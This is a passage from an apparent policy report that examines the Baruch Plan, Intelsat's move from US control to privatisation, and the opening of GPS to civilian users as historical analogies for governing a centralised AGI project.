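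The American stockpile was tiny, but secrecy was so strict that few officials knew this. In January 1946 military planners drew up a war plan that assumed 196 bombs when the country had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 when Lilienthal told him how few there were. The offer to disarm therefore covered a handful of weapons and, much more importantly, the factories and knowledge that could produce thousands. By 1949 the stockpile had passed 100.

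In August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech, Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a Soviet bomb, and Soviet spies had already obtained information from Los Alamos.

At the UN most delegations sided with the United States. Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico all supported Baruch's approach at the meeting where Gromyko presented his draft, though Canada suggested settling the substance before the veto. In October the physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, an adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether. Molotov, the foreign minister, then proposed adding permanent international control and inspection bodies to the Soviet position, and Stalin agreed in November. But these bodies would have been part of the Security Council system, so the dispute over the veto remained.

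In the last days of December, the UN commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. The plan was effectively dead by early 1947, though token debate continued into 1948. In November 1948, a Soviet directive still instructed diplomats to treat a proposed system of quotas for atomic production as useless unless a ban on the weapons came first.

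The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, to the surprise of most American intelligence officers and military planners. Groves had usually predicted that the Soviets would need twenty years. Bush and his colleague James Conant had come much closer in September 1944, when they told the Secretary of War that other countries could catch up in four years. Truman received Groves's estimate rather than theirs, and it made the monopoly look much more valuable than it was.

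In November 1951 the United States, Britain and France proposed that countries disclose and verify all their armed forces step by step. They would keep the UN majority's atomic plan unless someone devised a system at least as good. The Soviet Union rejected this on November 16 and again asked for a ban, according to a US government chronology in the archive of ICAAD, a human rights group. The General Assembly dissolved the atomic commission in January 1952 and gave its work to a new Disarmament Commission.

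In 1953 Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology with countries that promised not to build weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957 to promote and inspect civilian programs. It was much weaker than Baruch's proposed Authority, since it was not meant to own the world's uranium or run its plants. The United States gave away reactor know-how under Eisenhower's program and could not take it back. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), an article for the Los Alamos laboratory, lists France, India and Pakistan among the countries that received peaceful help and later built weapons.

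### Did either side mean it?

Historians disagree about how sincere the American offer was. The case for sincerity is strongest for the consultants. Zaidi and Dafoe, citing the historians Barton Bernstein and Gregg Herken, conclude that the consultants believed their plan could work. The consultants' text supports this. It lists the bombs, the Oak Ridge and Hanford plants and the Los Alamos laboratory as things the United States would have to close, transfer or see other countries match, and warns that this loss of monopoly "cannot be indefinitely postponed." Propagandists would have had little reason to be so specific about what their own side would lose.

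The case is weaker for Baruch and Truman. In *The Winning Weapon*, Herken portrays Baruch as willing to accept a deal only if the United States made no substantial compromise. His sources include Baruch's remark about being a messenger boy, Wallace's criticism of the sequence, and an analysis Groves gave Congress in January 1946. Groves saw only two choices, an enforceable ban or "exclusive supremacy" for the United States and its dependable allies. Shane Maddock goes further in *Nuclear Apartheid* and calls the plan an "obvious propaganda ploy". Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* that some officials expected to win public credit for negotiating and to blame Moscow when the talks failed.

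Baruch may have been sincere in offering the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe report that most historians think he and his team regarded it as the most the United States could safely offer, and preferred no deal to a worse one. They could accept having no deal because they expected American superiority to last for decades. Oppenheimer thought the plan was "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement."

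David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, doubts that any version would have succeeded. In *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020), he examines cables from the last months of 1946 in which Stalin and Molotov paid close attention to the wording of Soviet proposals. Holloway thinks they wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly by presenting a coherent alternative, and did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. He quotes Gromyko, who judged forty years later that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb."

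Gromyko's remark is the weakest part of this evidence, since it is an old man's recollection published in his son's book. The cables are stronger evidence, though they mostly concern tactics, and Stalin may have had no reason to explain his aims to Molotov. The timing of the Soviet bomb program matters more, because Stalin had committed enormous resources to it before the Americans had any detailed plan for international control, and he did not slow it down during the negotiations.

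Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. They acknowledge having less evidence about Soviet thinking than about American thinking, but this still seems the best reading. If Stalin would have refused every plan, his refusal of this one is weak evidence about whether a fairer sequence would have persuaded a more willing government.

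### What writers on AI take from it

The Baruch Plan has interested writers on AI governance more than most episodes in the history of technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some use the postwar years to argue that a frightening new technology can briefly make radical proposals respectable. Emery-Xu and colleagues, for example, revive the consultants' idea of international control and argue that new technologies may need institutions of similar scope.

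The United States publicly proposed to give up its monopoly on the atomic bomb, an idea that would have seemed fanciful a few years earlier. But support faded within months, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that backing for such schemes can be "tenuous and cynical". The episode is a reason to discuss bold plans for AI, though it isn't an example of governments carrying one out.

Boudreaux and colleagues say that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and that rivals will distrust any AI proposal that locks in one country's lead. Molotov did condemn the plan in October 1946 as a device for keeping the American monopoly. But the accusation was useful to a government building its own bomb, so he would have had reason to make it even if the plan had been fair. Wallace's criticism is more persuasive, since he sat in Truman's cabinet and had no such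 motive. The record therefore supports the claim that the plan was unfair much better than the claim that a fair plan would have succeeded.

They also compare the plan with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. They think the treaty became possible only after the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. This fits the dates, but it is discouraging for anyone who hopes that the holder of a monopoly will negotiate early, because it suggests that agreement came after the monopoly had ended. The treaty also let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons.

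Nic Lewis, a Los Alamos historian whom Summerscales interviewed, concludes that preventing arms races requires a large international coalition acting in good faith. The 1946 talks can't establish that, because no such coalition formed and nobody could see what one would have achieved.

Others share Gibbons's doubt that the comparison is worth making. The critics Hatz surveys point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies develop it, and that its development is hard to detect. Zaidi and Dafoe list similar differences and add that a country with enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and retaliate gains little from having more, whereas there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful to a state. If they are right, the holder of an AGI monopoly would have even more reason to delay than the United States had. Hatz replies that such differences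 can make comparisons useful, since learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is informative.

The sequencing problem depends less on nuclear physics than most of the analogy with AI does. It arises whenever one party has the dangerous technology, the other must reveal something first, and neither can force the other to complete the deal. It would probably be worse for AI because compliance would be harder to verify. Nuclear plants are large and need unusual materials, but inspectors checking for AGI work would need to see what ordinary-looking data centres were computing, and the owners would have strong commercial and military reasons to hide that.

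### The missing exit terms

Baruch's promise was a poor exit condition. The United States would give up its bombs only at the last stage, with no date set, and only once controls were judged "adequate", without saying who would judge. No outside body could have enforced the promise, since the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. This is an early example of the commitment problem, and the Soviet government, which most needed to believe the promise, did not believe it.

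The consultants had suggested better terms, such as a charter that forbade certain steps until a set number of years had passed, or one that required the Authority to certify that it controlled raw materials before it took on other work. Certification would have let the Authority, rather than the United States, judge whether that condition had been met. Baruch's text left room for such provisions, but he never offered a draft of them, so we cannot know whether a dated, certified schedule would have changed any votes.

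If a centralized AGI project asked other countries to open their data centres to inspectors now, and promised them a share of control once it judged the world safe, they would be in the same position as the Soviet Union. Some might conclude, as Stalin did about the bomb, that they would be safer building their own AGI.

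## Intelsat: from a US-led monopoly to a private company

In 1964 the United States made a promise about communications satellites and kept it. The promise included dates and was narrower than the one it had asked other countries to rely on in 1946, which had no date and no outside judge. Its allies accepted American control of a worldwide satellite network, owned by the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat), on the understanding that everyone would renegotiate a few years later. The new terms ended the American majority and took management away from an American company. Competitors weakened Intelsat's own monopoly in the 1980s and 1990s, and its members turned it into a private company in 2001.

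### A corporation chartered by Congress

In the summer of 1960 AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that it planned a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why officials disliked the plan. AT&T was working on medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky and need many expensive ground stations to track them. Most telephone traffic ran between the United States and Europe, so the company had little reason to serve poor countries. The Kennedy administration wanted to reach those countries before Soviet influence did, and it wanted a quick success in space after Yuri Gagarin's flight in April 1961. It came to favour geosynchronous satellites, which keep pace with the Earth's rotation and can each serve simple ground stations across a third of the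 globe.

Officials then argued over who should own the satellites. The State and Justice Departments preferred public ownership, while the Defense Department expected a private company to be faster. According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Communications Satellite Corporation*, one group of senators wanted the government to own the system, while Senator Robert Kerr, allied with AT&T and RCA, wanted to leave it to industry.

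Congress settled on a hybrid in the *Communications Satellite Act of 1962*. The Communications Satellite Corporation, or COMSAT, would be a private, for-profit company and would "not be an agency or establishment of the United States Government". Telephone and telegraph companies could hold up to half of the voting shares, and no other investor could hold more than a tenth. Shareholders would elect twelve of the fifteen directors and the President would appoint three, and all fifteen had to be American citizens. The President would supervise COMSAT's dealings with foreign governments, and the FCC would regulate the company.

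Congress reserved the right to change or repeal the Act at any time. It also allowed additional satellite systems if they were "required in the national interest", a phrase that President Reagan relied on 22 years later.

COMSAT (1978) dates the company's founding to February 1, 1963. The company raised $200 million from investors in June 1964, but it had no rockets, so it bought launches from NASA. Until 1979, Western Europe had no rocket that could carry a communications satellite toward geosynchronous orbit, and a 1965 presidential directive barred American launches of communications satellites outside Intelsat. The monopoly therefore depended on control of the rockets at least as much as on agreement among the members.

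### The interim agreements

European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but concluded that they lacked the technology, so they negotiated as a bloc instead. The United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. It also kept the talks out of the United Nations, where it expected the Soviet Union to cause delay and developing countries to demand one vote per country. The two sides met in Rome in February 1964 and signed an agreement in Washington on August 20.

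The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) gave members joint ownership of the satellites, in proportion to what they paid toward an estimated cost of $200 million. Each member kept its own ground stations. An Interim Communications Satellite Committee of the larger investors made the decisions, and COMSAT managed the system on the Committee's behalf. Because the agreement itself named COMSAT as manager, the Committee could set COMSAT's fee but could not vote to replace it.

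Members could also use inventions and data from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, but only in equipment for Intelsat or its successor. The arrangement excluded rockets, so a European company could learn to make parts for an Intelsat satellite without coming much closer to being able to launch a competing satellite.

### What the votes were worth

Each member's votes equalled its quota, the percentage of the costs it paid. Negotiators based quotas on estimated international telephone traffic and also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American quota because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

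The United States began with 61.0% of the votes, according to the annex to the 1964 agreement. Forethought gives 60.1%, but the nineteen founding quotas add up to 100% only with the annex's figure. The difference affects whether the US could lose its majority through enlargement. When a country joined, everyone else's quota shrank in proportion, but newcomers' original quotas together could not exceed 17%, so enlargement could never take the founders below 83% of their starting shares. For the US, 83% of 61.0 is 50.6, which is a majority and close to the 50.5% floor that Forethought reports, while 83% of 60.1 is only 49.9.

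Ordinary questions needed only a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could always win. But fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts, launches, user charges and COMSAT's pay, needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member had. If the Committee had not agreed after sixty days, the margin fell to 8.5 votes for those decisions needed to launch the first satellites and cover the globe by late 1967.

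| | At signing, 1964 | If newcomers had taken the full 17% at once |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| European founders | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Japan and Australia | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |
| Votes needed for a major decision | 73.5 | 63.1 |
| Votes needed after sixty days, where the lower margin applied | 69.5 | 59.1 |

At signing, the United States could not pass a major decision with only Canada, Japan and Australia behind it, because together they had 69.5 votes, four too few. It also needed Britain, France or Germany, or a couple of smaller European members, so the Europeans could block a decision if they all held together. After sixty days they no longer could, because 69.5 votes were then exactly enough. The match is so precise that the negotiators must have chosen the number for this purpose. Europe had gained the power to delay the first global system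 by two months, and a longer-lasting say over everything else on the list.

New members weakened the European bloc further, because the founders' votes shrank while the margins stayed fixed at 12.5 and 8.5. If new members held 17 votes, the United States could have passed a major decision without any European founder. It would then have had to win over poorer countries, the ones it had set up the system to impress.

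The other members could not overrule the United States on a major decision without 12.5 more votes than it had, which would have required the American share to fall to 43.75% or lower. The United States could therefore have lost its majority and kept its veto, so the veto did not depend on the disputed decimal. In practice the Committee made most of its decisions unanimously.

### A promise with a timetable

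Article IX of the 1964 agreement required the Committee to recommend permanent arrangements within a year of the global system's opening, and no later than January 1, 1969. The United States then had three months to convene a conference. The parties would "seek to ensure" that a new agreement was reached as soon as practicable, so that it could take effect by January 1, 1970.

These terms firmly obliged the parties to negotiate but only weakly obliged them to reach an agreement. Nobody had promised to reduce the American vote. Article IX even listed making the interim arrangements permanent as one possibility for the Committee to consider. It did require the new system to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union (the UN agency for radio and telephone standards), to protect existing investments, and to give every party a chance to contribute to general policy. The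 interim agreement would continue until a permanent one replaced it, so delay would favour the United States.

The United States met its obligations. Its proposal for the permanent arrangements, circulated in October 1967, survives in a file of *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers*. The Committee reported in December 1968, and the conference opened in Washington on February 24, 1969, within the three-month limit. The Intelsat Plenipotentiary Conference's *List of Documents* (1969) lists the Committee's report among the first papers.

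Finishing the agreement took much longer. Delegates met in full conference in 1969 and early 1970 without settling the main questions. Japan and Australia then proposed a compromise, a working group spent the rest of 1970 turning it into a draft, and a final conference agreed on the text in May 1971. The agreement took effect on February 12, 1973, three years after the target, ending an interim arrangement that had lasted eight and a half years.

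Under the permanent agreement, no member could cast more than 40% of the votes, however much it used the system, and the cap affected only the United States. Management passed from COMSAT to Intelsat's own staff in a transition that ended in 1979. Every government had one vote in a new Assembly of Parties, while a Board of Governors, with seats based on investment, supervised daily business. Members also gained a procedure for setting up separate satellite systems, which the United States had wanted to keep forbidding.

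The United States could have blocked Intelsat's new agreement by not joining. The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981) took effect only once two thirds of the interim members had joined, and those members had to hold at least two thirds of the quotas. The United States held more than half, so the others could not reach the second threshold without it. It accepted a smaller role even though no court or stronger power could enforce the promise.

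### Why the United States agreed

Both sides expected the American lead to shrink. Forethought, drawing on the negotiating history, reports that American officials went into the 1964 talks expecting to make promises about the later agreement in exchange for early control. They tried to make the interim period as long as possible to get the most out of their technological lead. European governments accepted early American control because they expected to have more bargaining power later.

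The early years also mattered most to Washington, because members would choose the type of satellite only once. That choice would decide whether the network reached Africa, Asia and Latin America or mainly linked rich countries. With a majority on the Committee, the United States got its geosynchronous system, and satellites were in orbit before the conference met. Intelsat launched the first, Early Bird, in April 1965 and had satellites over the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

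The partners also had some leverage. A satellite link needs a ground station at each end, and other governments controlled the land and telephone networks in their countries. Each country had one vote in allocating radio frequencies. A member could leave Intelsat on three months' notice, after paying what it owed. If the United States had refused to negotiate in 1969, it might have lost some of its customers, even though it would have kept its votes in Intelsat.

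This combination is uncommon. Neither side had to rely much on the other's good intentions, because each could see that the bargain would look roughly fair to a self-interested American government in 1971. The Baruch Plan gave the Soviet Union no such reassurance.

### Rivals from above and below

Forethought only briefly covers Intelsat's later history, which includes a second loss of control, this time by Intelsat itself. In the 1970s it faced only small competitors. The Soviet Union set up a rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed tiny. Canada launched the first domestic communications satellite in 1972, and the United States followed in 1974.

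American control of rockets still protected Intelsat from more serious rivals. In 1974 France and Germany launched an experimental communications satellite, Symphonie, on an American rocket, after the US government insisted that they not use it commercially. This strengthened the case in Europe for an independent launcher. Europe's Ariane rocket first flew in 1979, the year COMSAT stopped managing Intelsat, and the European regional system Eutelsat had its own satellite in orbit by 1983. The United States had given up votes and management in Intelsat by treaty, but it lost its control of launches only because the Europeans built their own rocket.

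American companies challenged Intelsat next, applying in 1983 for permission to compete on international routes. In November 1984 President Reagan determined that separate international systems were required in the national interest, the condition Congress had set in the 1962 Act. At first these systems could not connect to the public telephone network, so Intelsat's main business remained protected. PanAmSat launched the first privately owned international satellite in 1988. The first transatlantic fiber-optic cable opened that year, and during the 1990s cables took over most of Intelsat's telephone traffic between fixed points.

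Competitors complained that Intelsat had unfair advantages. As an intergovernmental organisation, it was immune from lawsuits, and many countries did not tax it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, found another problem in an earlier report, *Competition in International Satellite Communications*. Each government had named a telecommunications body, known as a signatory, to invest in Intelsat on its behalf. Many signatories were also the regulators who decided which satellite companies could enter their markets, so a private rival might need a licence from one of Intelsat's owners.

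According to GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004), Intelsat's managers also thought that intergovernmental decision-making was too slow for a quickly changing market. Support among rich countries had weakened too. Intelsat could not charge different prices in different places, so when competition forced prices down on busy routes, customers in poor countries also paid less, and somebody had to bear the cost. After the Cold War, the United States cared less about winning over those customers.

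Intelsat moved some of its satellites to a new Dutch company, New Skies Satellites, as a first step toward breaking itself up. Forethought says the spin-off involved five satellites and took place in 1998, while GAO says the new company was created about a year before privatization. In 1999 Intelsat announced that it would become a private company.

### The ORBIT Act

In March 2000 Congress set its own terms for Intelsat's privatization by passing the Open-market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act, or ORBIT Act. The act required Intelsat to become a for-profit corporation without legal immunities, with a board largely independent of the former signatories. Intelsat also had to sell shares to the public, which would dilute the stakes of the telephone companies that had owned it.

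The United States could not order other governments to change a treaty organisation, and by this time it was a minority owner. Congress instead used access to the American market as leverage. It told the FCC to consider whether Intelsat had met the Act's conditions when deciding on Intelsat's licences. According to a 2003 FCC report, the FCC also could not authorise certain additional Intelsat services until privatisation met the Act's criteria. It could restrict other services if it found that competition would suffer.

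In August 2000 the European Commission warned that the ORBIT Act might conflict with American trade commitments and that the European Union would consider a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) if the United States used the Act against European interests. The dispute never reached the WTO because Intelsat did most of what Congress wanted.

On July 18, 2001, Intelsat transferred nearly all its assets and liabilities to Intelsat, Ltd., a holding company in Bermuda. The signatories received shares in proportion to their investments, so ownership was mostly unchanged at first. Former signatories held 86.1% of the company in July 2001 and still held 76.6% in May 2004. COMSAT, by then part of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, was the largest shareholder with 21.8%, and the Indian company Videsh Sanchar Nigam was second with 5.4%.

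The public share offering was supposed to change this, but its deadline was extended four times. Congress had originally set it for October 1, 2001. The FCC moved it to the end of 2002, citing poor market conditions. Congress then moved it to the end of 2003, the FCC to June 2004, and Congress again to June 2005. In December 2003 the FCC warned Intelsat that it would revoke its American licences if it missed the deadline. Intelsat filed papers for an offering in March 2004, when Satellite Today's *IPO Would Unshackle Intelsat From ORBIT Act* (2004) remarked that for a while it had looked as though such an offering would never happen. In May, after Congress had granted the latest extension, Intelsat withdrew the papers.

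In August 2004 Intelsat's board agreed to sell the company to four private investment firms. Congress then amended the Act so that Intelsat could skip the offering if it showed that former signatories had lost control. According to a note in the US Code, the FCC's order on the company's compliance took effect on April 15, 2005. The penalties were never used, though the threat of them probably had some effect, since losing the American market would have been a disaster for the company. Still, the history of the deadline suggests that a promise to act by a certain date is less reliable when its enforcer would rather grant an extension than impose the penalty.

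GAO asked companies and experts whether the ORBIT Act had opened foreign markets to competition. Most thought access had improved, but most credited WTO agreements and the general sale of state telephone companies rather than the Act. Only one of the five satellite companies GAO interviewed said the Act itself had helped. It reasoned that cutting the ownership link between national telephone companies and Intelsat had made the telephone companies more willing to buy from others. Some interviewees said old customers stayed with Intelsat out of habit or because changing their ground equipment would be expensive.

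The FCC had to report to Congress every year on the privatization, even after the reports were no longer needed. In 2015, Commissioner Ajit Pai compared the exercise to the film *Groundhog Day* in his *Statement of Commissioner Ajit Pai*, because the agency had reported success a decade earlier. The FCC was still filing the report in 2017.

### Service to poor countries

Governments kept the treaty organisation as a small body when they sold its satellites. The Assembly of Parties amended the treaty in November 2000 so that this body, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (ITSO), would check that the company, Intelsat, Ltd., kept its public-service obligations. The company had to maintain worldwide coverage and honour earlier commitments to customers in countries that depended heavily on its satellites and were poor or had few telephone lines.

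ITSO had no satellites of its own, so if the company stopped providing service, ITSO could complain but could not restore it. It also needed governments to approve the amended treaty that served as its new constitution. The treaty came into force for Ireland only on November 30, 2004, according to the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, 2009). By then the company had owned the satellites for more than three years.

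The design was still more careful than most privatizations. Governments identified the public purpose that a private owner would be most tempted to drop and kept an international body to monitor it. A project that handed AGI to private companies would also have to decide which duties should survive the sale, and whether the body monitoring them should have any other powers.

### The company after the sale

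Later owners treated Intelsat as an ordinary, heavily indebted business. The four investment firms completed their purchase in January 2005 for about $5 billion, including debt. In 2006 Intelsat bought PanAmSat, the competitor that had helped end its monopoly. Another investment firm, BC Partners, took control in 2008 in a deal that valued Intelsat at around $16 billion, again mostly debt. Intelsat sold shares to the public in 2013, twelve years after Congress's first deadline for doing so.

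The FCC then decided to move satellite companies out of radio frequencies that mobile telephone networks wanted. The companies negotiated together over compensation until February 2020, when their alliance broke up over Intelsat's demand for a larger share, de Selding reported for *Space Intel Report*. One hedge fund urged Intelsat's board to get a better deal from the FCC or declare bankruptcy and fight in court. Intelsat filed for bankruptcy in May 2020 with debts of nearly $15 billion, partly to finance the move to other frequencies and collect the payments the FCC had offered. It emerged from bankruptcy in February 2022 with less than half the debt.

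SES, a satellite company in Luxembourg, completed its purchase of Intelsat for $3.1 billion in July 2025. SES had already bought New Skies, Intelsat's Dutch spin-off, in 2006, so it now owned Intelsat, the spin-off and Intelsat's first private American rival. The purchase shows that the parts of a divided monopoly can merge again, though it did not restore the old monopoly, since SES competes with SpaceX's Starlink network, fiber cables and other satellite operators.

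### How far control moved

| Layer | Interim agreement, 1964 | Permanent agreement, 1973 | Private company, 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | COMSAT | Intelsat's own staff, fully from 1979 | Intelsat, Ltd. |
| Ownership | Members by quota, 61% American | Members by investment | Shareholders, at first mostly the old signatories |
| Access | Open to members of the International Telecommunication Union, through ground stations the Committee approved | Open on similar terms, with a procedure for separate systems | Commercial contracts, with ITSO monitoring service to poor countries |
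| Know-how | Shared among members for Intelsat's use; rockets excluded | Europe could launch its own communications satellites from 1979 | Spread among many companies and countries |
| Rule-making | The Committee, with an American majority | The Assembly and the Board, with the US vote capped at 40% | National regulators, chiefly the FCC in the United States |

Under the 1973 agreement, the United States transferred management of Intelsat and its voting majority to a body it did not control, and it could not have recovered either without the consent of other members. No higher authority ordered it to do this. Among the cases considered so far, this is the clearest example of a leading country giving up control because it had promised to.

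The 2001 transfer is harder to classify. Competition had already ended Intelsat's monopoly, so privatization affected a company that customers could do without. The transfer was partly voluntary, since Intelsat had decided to privatize before the ORBIT Act passed, and partly compelled, since Congress dictated the terms. Ownership hardly changed at first, and passed to outsiders only when private investors bought the company in 2005.

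Privatization returned some power to the United States. The intergovernmental Intelsat had been immune from lawsuits, and the United States had influenced it through votes, but the private company needed American licences. The FCC (2000) was considering its application to become a licensee before the transfer, and twenty years later an FCC decision about frequencies helped to push it into bankruptcy. So a country can give up its share of an organization and still control the market in which the successor has to operate.

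### Whether the United States gave up anything it valued

Critics of the Intelsat analogy can argue that the United States gave up only what had lost its value. The satellites' design was settled before the talks began. American armed forces had their own classified systems, so military communications did not depend on who ran Intelsat. The United States also kept control of the rockets for another six years. Even the 40% cap on votes may have made little difference in the long run, because shares depended on use of the system, and COMSAT's stake had fallen to 21.8% by 2001.

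The negotiating record suggests that the United States still cared about control, since American officials tried to prolong the interim period and keep the ban on separate systems. COMSAT lost a management role it had held for more than fourteen years. In 1971 the United States was still the network's largest user and the only country outside the Soviet Union able to launch its satellites, so the 40% cap took away a majority the country could have used for several more years.

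The objection is much stronger as an explanation of why the United States kept its promise. It could accept renegotiation because it had already got most of what it wanted, its advantage was shrinking, and it needed foreign partners to make the network work. The Intelsat case is therefore good evidence that a leading power will honour an agreement to renegotiate when it expects to be weaker by the time the talks begin, but it provides very little evidence about how a leader that expects to be stronger would act.

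An AGI project might be in the second position. Forethought, which later based its draft treaty for such a project on the Intelsat agreements, suggests that the United States might again trade long-term influence for control over the important early decisions. But it accepts that the country may be less willing to do so if its dominance grows over time. Under the 1964 terms, a leader in that situation could have convened the conference on schedule, negotiated for years without agreeing to anything, and kept its majority throughout.

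## GPS: opened to civilian users, still run by the US military

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a set of American satellites whose signals let a receiver work out its location and the time. The US military built the system and kept the most accurate signal for itself. In May 2000 the military stopped degrading the signal that everyone else used, six years before the deadline President Clinton had set. In 2007 President Bush agreed to stop buying satellites that could degrade it. But GPS users, unlike Intelsat members, have never had a vote on how the system runs.

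### How a receiver finds its position

Each satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. The receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies that by the speed of light, which gives its distance from the satellite. Three such distances would be enough if the receiver had a perfect clock. Ordinary receivers have cheap ones, so they use a fourth satellite and solve four equations of this form:

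measured distance = √[(x − X)² + (y − Y)² + (z − Z)²] + c × b

Here X, Y and Z are the satellite's coordinates and c is the speed of light. The four unknowns are the receiver's coordinates (x, y and z) and its clock error, b.

A GPS receiver has to rely on the satellite's clock and reported position without checking them. The signal travels at the speed of light, 300 metres per microsecond, so a clock error of a third of a microsecond puts the measured distance off by 100 metres.

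GPS satellites rely on their operator for accurate clock and orbit data. *The Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995), a RAND Corporation study for the White House, describes five monitoring stations, from Hawaii to Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean, that track the satellites. A control centre in Colorado calculates how far each clock and orbit has drifted and sends up corrections once a day. The early satellites could go only three and a half days without an update, so the United States could never have launched GPS and then left it for others to use.

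The satellites broadcast two codes, an open one for everybody and a more precise one that the military can encrypt. In the 1970s engineers expected cheap receivers using the open code to be accurate to 100 metres at best, but tests showed an accuracy of 20 or 30 metres. The Pentagon did not want every foreign army to have that accuracy, so it developed Selective Availability, a deliberate error in the open signal. Leick's *Letter from the Editor* explains that the operators produced the error by altering the broadcast orbit data and making the satellite clocks jitter. Military receivers contained a security module that removed the error.

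### Civilian use before 1983

On September 1, 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace. Two weeks later the Reagan administration announced that civilian aircraft could use GPS once it was working. Popular histories treat this announcement as the moment GPS changed from a military system to a civilian one, and Pace and colleagues call it the first American pronouncement on civil use.

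The Pentagon had announced civilian access more than two years earlier. McLaughlin (1997), in *The Commercialization of the Global Positioning System*, a paper for the Air Force's staff college, quotes a notice that the Secretary of Defense published in the Federal Register in April 1981. In it, the Pentagon promised access to civilian users worldwide but limited their accuracy to the best that national security allowed, which it then expected to be about 200 metres and would review every year.

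As early as 1973, an Air Force officer who had worked on a forerunner of GPS suggested that a single system might serve both civil and military needs. The designers had learned to expect civilian demand from their experience with Transit, the Navy's earlier navigation satellites. The Navy had coded Transit's signals to keep outsiders off, but it released the codes in 1967 under civilian pressure. By 1983 Transit had nearly 39,000 users, about 800 of them military. GPS had two codes, so it could admit civilians without giving them full access. Congress also liked the prospect of closing older navigation systems, and in 1978 it told the President to study how to reduce the overlap among them.

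Reagan's announcement gave presidential backing to a plan that few people outside the Pentagon had noticed, and it scored a diplomatic point against the Soviet Union. It did not set a level of accuracy or say how long the offer would last. American officials supplied those terms later, through the International Civil Aviation Organization. In 1991 they promised free service for at least ten years from 1993. In 1992 they extended this to the foreseeable future and promised six years' notice before ending the service. The promises were unilateral and carried no penalty if broken, but six years would at least have given airlines time to install another navigation system.

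### Selective Availability and the ways around it

The Air Force turned on Selective Availability, a deliberate error in the civilian GPS signal, on March 25, 1990, according to the government's *GPS SA Event Talking Points*, and turned it off that September. The United States was preparing for war with Iraq and had too few military receivers, so it bought more than 10,000 civilian ones, and the error would have misled the soldiers using them. About 90 percent of the receivers that coalition forces used in the war were commercial models. The Air Force restored the error on July 1, 1991.

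Civilians soon learned to correct the error themselves. In differential GPS, an operator places a receiver at a point whose position surveyors have measured exactly. The operator can then work out the true distance to each satellite, calculate the error in each signal, and radio corrections to other receivers. The corrections work for nearby receivers because they pick up almost the same errors. The method corrects errors added by the Pentagon as well as those caused by the atmosphere.

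Private companies sold these corrections by subscription, and some claimed accuracies of about 45 centimetres. Other parts of the US government gave them away. The Coast Guard was building a network to guide ships into harbour to within 10 metres, and the Federal Aviation Administration planned one for aircraft that would cover the whole country. So one department was spending public money to remove an error that another had introduced. The networks also had other purposes, such as warning pilots quickly when a satellite failed, and the government kept them after 2000.

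Pentagon officials replied that an enemy would find differential GPS harder to use than the plain signal, and that American forces could jam or destroy the ground stations in a war. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) rejected both arguments. Its committee thought any enemy able to build GPS-guided weapons could also install a correction station. The stations were small, took less than an hour to set up and could broadcast in bursts too short to find easily. The committee noted that commercial and government services already offered accuracy approaching one metre in most populated parts of the world. It recommended jamming the open signal in a war zone, which would also defeat differential GPS.

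Selective Availability still gave the military some protection, though how much depended on the weapon and the target. Pace and colleagues modelled an advanced short-range missile that would land within about 600 metres of its target half the time without GPS. That distance fell to 215 metres with the degraded signal and to about 160 metres without the deliberate error, so the missile's owner could get most of the benefit from the degraded signal. The error made a large difference against cruise missiles aimed at a single lightly built structure, provided the attacker knew exactly where the target was.

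### The 1996 directive

Congress acted before the President did. UNOLS's *Defense Authorization Conference Report*, a copy of the text kept by an association of American oceanographic laboratories, contains a ban on Selective Availability, the Pentagon's deliberate degrading of the GPS signal, after May 1, 1996. The ban would lapse if the Pentagon submitted a plan that included ways of denying GPS to hostile forces. Congress did not require a working system, and the Pentagon went on degrading the signal after that date.

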